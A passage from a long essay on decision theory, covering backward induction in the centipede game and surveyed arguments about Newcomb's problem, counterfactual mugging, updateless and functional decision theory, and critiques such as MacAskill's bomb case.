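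A slip is a good explanation for one strange move but a poor one for several. Suppose in a longer game Bob starts with a one in a million suspicion that Ann always passes. If she doesn't, he thinks she passes only by accident, 1 percent of the time. After she passes once, an accident is still about 10,000 times as likely as her being someone who always passes. After three passes, the two explanations are about equally likely, because 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in a million. After four, it is about 100 times as likely that she always passes. Bob then does better to keep passing until near the end.

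*Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea, 2004) explores the other possibility, that the player had different motives. In Perea's model, players who see an unexpected move still believe that their opponent is choosing optimally, but make the smallest possible change to their beliefs about what the opponent wants. For example, Bob might decide that Ann would rather see him get $4 than take $2 herself. He could still expect her to prefer $4 to $3 on her second turn, so he would take.

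Bob should learn what he can about Ann from a move he has seen her make, whereas the man at the cliff only imagines walking and shouldn't infer from this that he has stopped being afraid. Ann has to allow for this when she decides what to do. Even on the causal reading, she can't hold Bob's opinion of her fixed, because passing would influence it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has already formed his opinion of the player when the player chooses.

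The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that if someone departed from the backward-induction path, rational players would not necessarily go on to use their backward-induction strategies. In *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), Pettit and Sugden raised a related objection about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they know how many rounds there are, backward induction implies that they should defect in every one. The usual argument for this assumes that players believe they will be rational in later rounds, and Pettit and Sugden thought that the players had no right to this belief.

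*Decision-making and the backward induction argument*, a 1999 paper, tries to save the conclusion with the weaker assumption that players merely lack the belief that they will be irrational later. That helps at the start of the game, but a player who has just seen a move she can't explain may well start to believe more irrational moves are coming.

Standard probability theory doesn't settle the matter, because if Bob was certain that Ann would take at once, his probabilities conditional on her passing are undefined. Brandenburger shows that this gap can undermine the argument for stopping. Bob is certain he won't get a turn, so he expects $1 whatever he plans to do on it, and planning to pass counts as rational. Ann can therefore believe that he is rational and will pass, so she passes, and the game continues despite common belief in rationality.

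The problem is that Ann is relying on a belief of Bob's that her own move will refute. One remedy is to give each player a ranked list of hypotheses. If Bob sees something that his main hypothesis excludes, he moves to the next one. When two plans do equally well on his main hypothesis, he has to prefer the one that does better on the next. With this change, common belief in rationality implies that Ann stops at once, however long the centipede game is.

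### Two opposite theorems

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, Robert Aumann (1995) proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann assumed what he called substantive rationality, which means that each player would choose rationally at every point where it could be their turn, even at points they know play won't reach.

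Critics answered that if Ann did pass, rationality wouldn't be common knowledge, so the argument would lose its basis. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) calls this reasoning unsound, but also offers a new proof that avoids the objection. The proof assumes only that the players choose rationally on the turns they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start.

Under this assumption, a three-move game must end on Ann's first turn. If it reached her second turn, she would take the larger stack. Bob would have known this when he passed, so he would have chosen $3 over $4, which isn't rational. The game therefore can't get past Bob's turn. If it reached his turn, Ann would have passed knowing that he would take, so she would have chosen $1 over $2, which isn't rational either.

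The proof doesn't assume that anyone would be rational on a turn that doesn't come. It shows that Ann will stop if the assumption holds, but not what would happen if she passed. By Aumann's definition, a choice is rational unless the player knows that another would have given a higher payoff, so Ann's decision to stop can be rational even if she has no idea what Bob would do. Aumann also says that the weaker assumption doesn't lead to backward induction in every game.

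During a round table at a 1998 conference, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does *not*. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* explains how both could be correct when they were apparently using the same definitions. They interpreted the counterfactual "if the player were to reach this point, he would be rational there" differently.

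Another game that Brandenburger discusses shows the difference. Ann can stop at once, in which case each player gets $2. If she continues, Bob can stop, in which case each gets $1. If he continues too, Ann chooses between nothing for either of them and $3 each. Under backward induction, both players continue and get $3 each.

Suppose instead that both know that Ann will stop at once, that Bob would stop if he had a turn, and that Ann would choose the $3 if she had the last move. Ann is being rational, since continuing would get her $1 instead of $2. On Aumann's reading, Bob's plan is irrational, because he would still know on his turn that Ann would choose the $3. On Stalnaker's reading, he would be surprised to have a turn, and he might conclude that Ann makes mistakes and will probably choose nothing at the end. If he thinks the chance of that is above 2/3, he should stop. Both players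 are then rational, and they get $2 each when they could have had $3 each.

Stalnaker (1998) concludes in *Belief revision in games* that whether a player's choice is rational depends on both her beliefs and her policy for revising them after a surprise. Ann can know that Bob is rational without knowing which policy he has.

Bob could also interpret Ann's move more charitably. She gave up a certain $2, which makes sense only if she is hoping for $3, so he should continue. Game theorists call this forward induction. By similar reasoning, he should take the money in the centipede game, because if Ann gave up $2 hoping for $4, she is planning to take on her next turn. Brandenburger reports a proof by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi that common belief in rationality does lead to the backward-induction path if the model includes every belief each player might have. In such a model,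 Bob can look for a belief that would explain Ann's move before he decides she made a mistake.

Game theorists still debate how suspicious a player should be after a surprising move. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) describes a principle of parsimony, under which players assume that someone has departed from her strategy only when that is needed to explain how the game reached its current point. But it acknowledges that a departure they have seen may hint at another they haven't. In the game with the $3 prize, Bob would continue if he followed parsimony and treated Ann's move as a single exception, but he would stop if he took it as a sign of more mistakes to come.

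## Is "more than I would otherwise get" a reason to act?

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis remarked that the two sides in Newcomb's problem rely on different conditionals. One-boxers rely on two indicative conditionals, that they will be millionaires if they take one box and that they won't be if they take both. Two-boxers, including Lewis, rely on the counterfactual that they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one box.

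The two sides therefore mean different things by success. For one-boxers it means going home with the million, and for two-boxers it means taking everything that was there to take, even if that was only $1,000. Lewis thought the two-boxer's only real choice was whether to take the thousand.

By the two-boxer's standard, anyone who takes both boxes is certain to succeed and anyone who takes one is certain to fail, even if she becomes a millionaire. A one-boxer may wonder why she should care about that kind of success. A player who goes home with $1,000 has only $1,000 to spend, even if she would otherwise have had nothing.

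### An argument about aims

Harold Noonan thinks that this kind of success can't justify taking both boxes. His *Two-boxing is irrational*, which appeared in the journal *Philosophia* in 2015, concerns a player who has decided to take both boxes and believes that she will, but hasn't done it yet. Noonan calls her a committed two-boxer and argues as follows:

1. She can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, since all the evidence points to the million.
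2. So she can't justify taking both merely by saying that she will get more than nothing that way.
3. She can't justify it merely by saying that she will get more than she would if she took one box.
4. She has no other justification.
5. If someone committed to an act can't justify it, the act isn't rational for her.

Noonan concludes that taking both boxes is irrational for a committed two-boxer, and so irrational in general.

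The third step depends on a principle he calls RATGEN, which covers aims that a person can state only by using the word "would". According to RATGEN, such an aim justifies an act only if, together with her beliefs, it gives her a further aim that she can state without "would" and that the act achieves.

Noonan describes a businessman who is obsessed with making more from every deal than a rival would have made in his place. He can now make $900,000 easily, $2 million by honest hard work, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. Together, his obsession and this belief give him the aim of making more than $1 million. That aim rules out the easy deal, but it gives him no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million, because either is more than $1 million.

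The committed two-boxer wants to get more than she would by taking one box. She trusts the predictor, so she believes the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone. Stated more plainly, then, her aim is to get more than nothing. But Noonan says this aim doesn't favor taking both boxes, because she still can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one. A committed one-boxer, by contrast, aims to get a million, and she doesn't expect to do so by taking both.

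Under RATGEN, it isn't always irrational to turn down a chance of mutual benefit. Noonan contrasts the two-boxer with David Hume's farmer, whose neighbor's corn is ripe today and whose own will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer is sure his neighbor won't help him tomorrow, whatever he does today. He stays at home, and he can justify this by his aim of spending the day in leisure, which he can state without using "would".

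### Cutting a loss

People often act to do better than they otherwise would. Suppose a woman paid $1,000 for shares that she can sell today for $400 and is sure will be worthless tomorrow. She sells them to lose less than she otherwise would. RATGEN allows this, because she believes she would lose $1,000 by waiting and so has the plainer aim of losing less than $1,000.

The principle is harder to apply when someone doesn't know how badly things would otherwise go. Suppose a shopkeeper expects a flood to ruin everything on his ground floor, but he has lost his stock list and doesn't know what the stock is worth. He has time to carry one crate upstairs, and he knows that crate is worth $1,000. If he carries it, he will lose $1,000 less than he otherwise would, which is obviously a good reason to do so. But he can't turn this reason into an aim of losing less than a particular sum, because he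 doesn't know which sum to choose.

The natural solution is to give the businessman a plainer aim that doesn't name a sum, such as losing less than the value of everything now on the ground floor. But a two-boxer can then do the same. She wants to get more than she would by taking one box, and she knows that if she took one box, she would get exactly what is in the opaque box. So she has the aim of getting more than the opaque box contains, which she can state without "would". She is certain to achieve it if she takes both boxes and certain to fail if she takes one. She therefore seems to satisfy RATGEN in the same way as the businessman.

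In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Noonan responds to a referee's similar suggestion that a two-boxer could aim to leave no money on the table. He says that someone could have this aim, but it isn't part of the aim of getting as much money as possible, which is all the player in Newcomb's problem cares about. If she cared about clearing the table for its own sake, she might not mind going home with almost a million dollars less.

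That is a fair reply to someone who values an empty table for itself. But the two-boxer's aim comes from wanting more money than she would get by the alternative. If Noonan says that this isn't a way of wanting as much money as possible, he is relying on a view about which comparison counts, and RATGEN doesn't supply one. In this second paper he offers the principle only tentatively and says his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

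We can't use the shopkeeper's case to decide which comparison counts, because carrying a crate upstairs is no evidence about the flood, and both comparisons favor carrying it. He will lose less if he carries it than he will if he doesn't, and he will also lose less than he would have lost otherwise.

### When the player can see the money

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Fred could see $1,000,000 in the left box and $1,000 in the right, and took only the left. Erica agrees that he was wrong to leave the $1,000 behind.

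The same is true in RATGEN. If Fred had wanted more than he would get from the left box alone, his plainer aim would have been to get more than $1,000,000, which he could have done only by taking both boxes. Chloe's left box was empty, so her plainer aim was to get more than nothing, which she too could do only by taking both.

A player with an opaque box knows that if she could see inside, she would have a good justification for taking both boxes, whatever she saw. The committed two-boxer is even fairly sure she would see an empty box. But Chloe believes the box is empty because she looked, while the committed two-boxer believes it because she expects to take both boxes. If she learned that she was going to take only one, she would change her mind about the contents. Followers of EDT think this difference matters to what she should do, and followers of CDT think it doesn't.

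### Being certain of your own choice

Once the player is certain that she will take both boxes, the usual ratio for the probability of the million given that she takes one box is undefined. Noonan uses this against her, arguing that the probability was high before she decided and that her decision made it undefined without lowering it.

But an undefined probability can't support his first step either, because it gives her no reason to think she will get more than nothing if she takes one box. Noonan has to appeal to what she believed before she decided, and he would need to explain why she should keep that belief once the probability it was based on is undefined.

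His argument works better if she isn't quite certain. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will take one box, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The probability that she takes one box and finds the million is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. Dividing by 0.001 gives 0.99, so she should still expect the million given that she takes one box. Yet the overall probability that the million is there is only 0.00099 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1 percent. She can be nearly sure that the box is empty without denying the first step. Noonan mentions in a note that the conditional probability stays high in this case, so his argument doesn't depend on the undefined ratio.

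Another of Noonan's notes raises a bigger problem for his argument. He accepts that a committed two-boxer who thinks the box is empty must also believe that she will get $0 if she takes one box. He says she can believe this consistently because she doesn't believe that she will take only one. But this is an indicative conditional too. If she is allowed to use it, she can say that she will get more than nothing by taking both boxes and won't by taking one, which is the justification Noonan says she lacks. He could reply that she should go by the conditional probability instead, but a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept that.

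### What the alternative is for

A two-boxer may also reject RATGEN outright by arguing that choosing means comparing an act with its alternatives. Stalnaker wrote, in the letter where he proposed the causal formula, that what matters in deliberation is how the result of an act compares with what would happen if the chooser did something else. On this view, the comparison doesn't need a further aim to support it.

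One-boxers make comparisons too. Chloe and Erica's predictor is 90 percent reliable, and Erica imagines making the choice many times. She would average $900,000 by always taking one box and $101,000 by always taking both, so she takes one.

Chloe objects that Erica has more money in front of her in the first series of games than in the second. She says a fair comparison would be between the two acts within a single series. Taking both then yields $1,000 more, just as it does in the causal calculation for a single choice.

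Erica could answer that Chloe has to invent one of the two averages. In a two-boxer's series, taking one box would have averaged $100,000, but anyone who always takes one box should expect more. Chloe would say that she needs the invented figure to know how she would have done with the boxes she was actually given.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a chance of a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The predictor had decided whom to reward and had put the money in place before they chose.

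Lewis hoped to find a version of this answer that one-boxers would have to accept. He imagined a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. But this game is impossible. If the player expects the million to go to people who take one box, EDT recommends taking one box, so that choice isn't irrational. The same reasoning applies if she expects it to go to people who take both. If she expects no million either way, EDT recommends taking both for the extra $1,000. Taking one box is then irrational, so the predictor would have to leave the million for people who do that, which contradicts her expectation.

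A follower of EDT can therefore never know in advance that a predictor will richly reward the choice she considers irrational. She can consistently keep treating the one-boxers' millions as evidence that they chose well, and two-boxers can consistently keep denying that they are, which Lewis called a standoff.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends Lewis's answer with a game in which the million goes to people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes only the opaque box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue usually gets $1,000,000 and Green usually gets $1,000, but Blue gives up $1,000 a month, and Green couldn't have done better.

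Wells then considers two players of Newcomb's problem. Eva follows EDT and takes one box, while Casey follows CDT and takes both. Suppose the predictor scans their brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have. Eva gets rich because she has the feature, just as Blue gets rich because of her eyes. In Wells's view, Casey envies Eva's opportunities but doesn't wish to choose as Eva does.

The comparison with eye color is open to doubt, because Green can't choose to have blue eyes, while Casey can choose to take one box. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a rational person never envies someone else's "mere choices" and thinks that two-boxers do. Casey can reply that if she had taken one box on any given day, she would have gone home with less.

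### A game in which Eva does worse

Wells wanted a game in which both players have the same opportunities and Eva still ends up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player must take the box, but she chooses whether to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is worth 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000 on average. Paying $3,000 for it results in an average loss of $2,000.

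A predictor also controls a light. After someone has filled the box, he forecasts whether the player will pay for it. If the box contains the check and he expects her to take the box for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

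If the predictor is always right, these are the average results given each choice, leaving out the fee:

| | She pays $3,000 for the box | She takes it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She sees that the light is on | gains $3,000 | gains $2,667 |
| She sees that the light is off | loses $3,667 | loses $4,000 |
| She hasn't seen the light | loses $2,000 | gains $1,000 |

When the light is on, paying is a sure sign that the box contains the check, because the predictor would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice and he had expected Eva to pay. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign that it contains the invoice. So if Eva looks, then according to EDT she should pay whether the light is on or off. But people who pay see the light off three times out of four, and they lose $2,000 on average.

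Eva can foresee all this, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. Half the time she gains $4,000 and half the time she loses $6,000, for an average loss of $1,000 a month. Casey has the same chance of getting the check, but she looks at the light and still takes the box for free, since the $3,000 would buy her nothing. She gains an average of $1,000 a month.

A defender of EDT could say that Eva loses money only because she can't commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that Casey does better even though she can't commit in advance either.

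Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that Wells's example can give rise to four different decision problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in every one. Weatherson (2024) explains the objection in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* Eva and Casey aren't in equivalent situations when they decide about the fee, because each knows which theory she will follow afterwards. Paying the fee does seem sensible for Eva, given what she expects to do if she looks. Even a follower of CDT would pay it if she expected to switch to EDT before seeing the light.

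Weatherson replies that the original taunt has the same flaw. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If it is unfair to compare the winnings of people with different expectations, one-boxers can't cite their millions as an argument for one-boxing.

### Riches that depend on an irrelevant prize

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks that the one-boxers' riches don't vindicate EDT because their success doesn't carry over to other problems. Weatherson gives an example that avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The demon has also predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. If that doesn't help, the demon guesses at random.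 The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, player says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "down". The demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, so she gets 44. If she had said "up", the demon would probably have foreseen that and guessed at random, for an average of 34. But because she says different things after heads and tails, the demon can always tell how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

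Followers of CDT disagree about this game. Gallow's version of the theory recommends saying "up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

If the prize of 400 were only 50, a follower of Gallow's theory would average 39.5, less than a follower of EDT. But a player can win that prize only after heads, when she should say "up" according to both theories. The prize has no bearing on what she should say after tails, the only case where the theories differ.

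## Can a payoff in a world that did not happen be a reason to act?

After a player in Weatherson's game has seen tails, she can no longer win the prize of 400, so followers of CDT and EDT ignore it. Some people think a chooser should sometimes take such a prize into account. Their standard example is counterfactual mugging.

### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov posted the puzzle on March 19, 2009, according to *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. She learns the rules only after the toss, when the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the $100.

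| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is someone who would pay | gains $10,000 | loses $100 | gains $4,950 |
| She is someone who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The story rules out the usual reasons for paying. She will never meet Omega again, her choice has no other effects, and she had no chance to promise anything beforehand. People who would pay still do better on average if Omega is fallible, as long as it predicts correctly with probability above 0.505.

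According to an older LessWrong page on the puzzle, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. Paying has no effect on the coin. It also isn't evidence of a prize, as taking one box is in Newcomb's problem, because she already knows that the coin landed tails. If she pays, it may be true that she would have received $10,000 after heads, but she loses $100 and receives nothing.

### Choosing a policy first

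Under updateless decision theory, she pays. An updateless chooser compares policies, each of which specifies an act for every situation that might arise. She evaluates them using the probabilities she had before she learned which situation she was in, and then does what the best policy specifies for that situation. With the ordinary method, she would first update on the tails result and then compare acts.

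An updateless chooser still uses what she learns. MacAskill objected that if she had expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, she would have to order avocado because it looked better beforehand. Abram Demski, who defends updateless choice, replied that "order whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy even before she found out. Suppose she thought there was a 70 percent chance that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. Always ordering avocado has an expected value of 0.7, compared with 1 for ordering whichever she turns out to prefer.

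The two methods can give different answers when what she would do in one branch affects what she gets in another. Let w be the weight she gives to the heads branch when Omega asks for money. The value of paying is then 10,000w − 100(1 − w) dollars. If she uses her present credence in heads, w is 0 and the value is −$100. An updateless chooser keeps w at 0.5, even though she is certain that the coin landed tails, so she values paying at $4,950.

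Before the toss, she might actually have received the $10,000. Afterwards, only a version of her in a world she knows isn't actual could receive it, so her reason to pay would be that "the counterfactual me benefits." An updateless chooser gives that benefit the same weight as before. Any weight above about 1 percent would be enough to make her pay.

Her answer also depends on which other branches she counts. Suppose she might have met a different predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If the probability of meeting him was p and she would otherwise have met Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. When Omega asks for the $100, she knows she hasn't met the other predictor, but an updateless chooser has to include him in the calculation anyway.

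A player might also pay because she suspects that she is a simulation. After heads, Omega could make its prediction by simulating her being asked for $100. If she can't tell whether she is the simulation, the request doesn't prove that the coin landed tails, and paying might earn the real player $10,000. That would be a benefit in the actual world, so this argument changes the puzzle. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. If the simulation isn't conscious, anyone who is conscious knows that she is real. And a selfish simulation has no reason to care what the real player gets.

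The puzzle can arise without a superhuman predictor. According to LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant prefers a card game to counterfactual mugging, because counterfactual mugging feels like a trick, whereas in the card game the player creates the situation herself by withholding information. Suppose her card is equally likely to be high or low, and she can show it to an opponent who knows how she reasons. He announces his probability, p, that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she always hides her card, he says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those, but he knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card. That averages 50 cents, so always hiding is the better policy. But when her card is low, hiding it costs her 25 cents, and she would have benefited from the policy only if the card had been high.

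### Benefits she has already received

People often discuss counterfactual mugging together with Parfit's hitchhiker. A woman is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. They are now in town, next to a cash machine, and he can't make her pay.

Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver's predictions are right 99 percent of the time. People who would pay get an average of 0.99 × $999,000, or about $989,000, while people who would refuse get an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. But once she is in town, she is alive whether or not she pays. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defense of FDT, points out that followers of both CDT and EDT would refuse to pay, so a driver who predicts well would leave them in the desert.

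Her rescue actually happened, so if she pays because of it, she is paying for something she has. The world in which she died is only a comparison. LessWrong calls cases like hers "all-upside", because updateless choice gives a better result in the chooser's own situation. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the benefit goes to other possible selves.

An actual benefit can still be a poor reason to act. Many people would pay the driver out of gratitude or honesty, but Bentham's Bulldog gives an example without those motives. A predictor finds everyone in a deep sleep and wakes only the people he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. He is right 99.9 percent of the time. He woke one woman thirty years ago. If being rescued is a reason for the hitchhiker to pay, then being awake seems to be a reason for this woman to cut off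 her leg. But she will stay awake whether or not she does it.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a related puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention, the money will be in her account by morning, and she can keep it even if she doesn't drink. But she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do.

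If she manages to form the intention, she actually receives the million, just as the hitchhiker is rescued. Drinking the toxin won't earn her anything if she fails to form the intention.

| Case | What she knows when she acts | Where the benefit is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | the predictor's record, but not what is in the opaque box | perhaps in the box in front of her |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | the driver rescued her | in the actual world, already received |
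| Toxin puzzle | whether the money has arrived | in her account, if she formed the intention |
| Counterfactual mugging | the coin landed tails | only in a world she knows isn't actual |

### Paying whichever way the coin lands

LessWrong credits Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it with a variant of the mugging called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It also pays $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. She has four possible policies:

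| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

In the original puzzle, a person who refuses to pay is $100 better off after tails than one who pays, but in this version she is $9,900 worse off however the coin lands. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which Omega asks for only $1, argues from this result against the view that people should stop caring about worlds in which an observation turned out differently.

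But a player can pay in this variant without caring about any other world. Suppose the coin landed heads. She will receive $10,000 in the actual world if Omega predicted that she would have paid after tails. She has no reason to treat heads and tails differently, so paying now is strong evidence that she would have paid after tails. Under EDT she therefore pays, even though she has seen the coin. She still refuses in the original puzzle, because paying there isn't evidence that she will receive any money. Under CDT she refuses in both, since Omega's prediction is already fixed.

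We could try to weaken the link between the two branches by having Omega ask for $200 after tails. Always paying would still be better than never paying, since it yields a net $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. But someone who reasons consistently will probably treat these two requests alike too, so her choice in one branch is still evidence about her choice in the other.

Suppose instead that what she does after heads tells her nothing about what she would have done after tails. Paying then helps only the version of her who sees the coin land the other way. To justify paying, she has to care about that other version or think that she should follow the best policy. She would need the same justification in counterfactual mugging, so the variant doesn't provide one. It does show that what she would have done in another branch can affect what she gets in this one.

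### Functional decision theory

A follower of FDT also pays Omega. As in the case of the two copies of one program, she chooses among the possible outputs of her decision function, which is Levinstein and Soares's term in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) for the rule that takes her from her situation to a choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares a chooser and her predictor to a calculator and someone who predicts that it will show 76 for 34 + 42. The display and the prediction both depend on the addition function, but neither causes the other.

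Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the theory (FDT) with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the player can see the $1,000,000 and the $1,000. On the causal reading, she would get $1,001,000 by taking both. A follower of FDT instead asks what would be true if FDT recommended taking both. The predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the million out, so she takes one box and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see.

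### A bomb in the box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the best-known example against the theory. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. He would put a bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and put nothing in either box if he predicted Left. He made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, he told her that he had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

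Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left and burns to death, because she reasons that if her decision function produced Left, it would have done so in the simulation too, and there would have been no bomb.

Suppose this death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. A policy of taking Left costs D divided by a trillion trillion on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than 100 trillion trillion. But once she knows about the bomb, taking Left costs D and taking Right costs $100. As in counterfactual mugging, she knows that the world in which she takes Left safely isn't actual.

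MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if someone is certain which state she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates it.

A reader of MacAskill's critique asked what the simulated chooser sees. If the simulated chooser sees an empty box, she takes Left. Someone who finds a bomb there can then conclude that the predictor has made one of his very rare mistakes, and even an updateless chooser can take Right. The example is a problem for FDT only if the predictor forecasts what the chooser would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 8, 2026) makes this condition explicit in its version of the story.

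A defender of a modified FDT had drawn a related distinction five days earlier, between straight and counterfactual predictors. A straight predictor forecasts what someone will do, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, while a counterfactual predictor forecasts what she would do in a situation that may never arise, as Omega does after heads. A straight predictor couldn't leave an informative note about the bomb, because he would have to write the note before running the simulation that determines whether he plants a bomb.

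On this account, choosing in front of a counterfactual predictor is like playing a game against another person. Suppose an extortionist can lock a company's data. The company can pay him $100 to unlock it or refuse and lose far more. He also loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he thinks will pay, and almost never one whose policy is to refuse. Very occasionally he misjudges such a company, and it suffers a large loss because of a policy that usually protects it. According to this defense, FDT's critics judge the refusal by its result once the attack has happened, while its defenders judge the policy across all the cases it covers, and the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle which standard is correct.

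The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, but it doesn't show that she should do it. By backward induction, a company whose data is already locked should pay the ransom, and an extortionist who expects payment will attack. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to honor a commitment that no longer benefits whoever made it, a disagreement acknowledged in the defense.

### Which predictions depend on the decision?

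MacAskill also points out that a predictor can be reliable without running anyone's decision function. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, the predictor could look only at nationality. A follower of FDT would then take both boxes, even though people who take one box still usually get more money, which was the original reason for taking one. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about the hitchhiker. A human driver judges her by cues such as her facial expression and doesn't run her decision function, so FDT, taken strictly, wouldn't tell her to pay.

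It is also unclear when two systems run the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign marks negative numbers there too, the calculator gives different answers from ours, but if it marks positive numbers, the calculator gives the same answers in another notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing beyond our interpretation determines which function it runs.

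The modified FDT avoids this question by having the chooser look for a way to match her inputs and outputs to the predictor's. She acts on a match only if she can check it and gain from it, and otherwise she follows CDT. She can match the two calculators by relabeling the minus signs. She finds no match with a predictor who looks only at nationality, so she takes both boxes. This makes the theory easier to apply, but it doesn't help with the bomb, where the predictor's simulation matches her exactly.

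### A blackmailer who rarely makes mistakes

In one of Schwarz's examples, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and the man is certain he will never face a similar situation again. According to FDT, he should refuse, since people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because the man can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

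With such a small payment, even which policy is best depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose ruin would cost the man $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens one in a thousand people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs at most $1. Refusing is the better policy only if the error rate is below about one in a million.

Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. People who pay do better than people who refuse once they are being blackmailed, though those who would refuse may do better in the population as a whole because fewer blackmailers approach them. Schwarz prefers to compare how people do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them, and thinks that followers of CDT generally do better by that test. A defender of FDT can answer that using this test already assumes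 we should judge a choice by its results in the situation the person actually faces.

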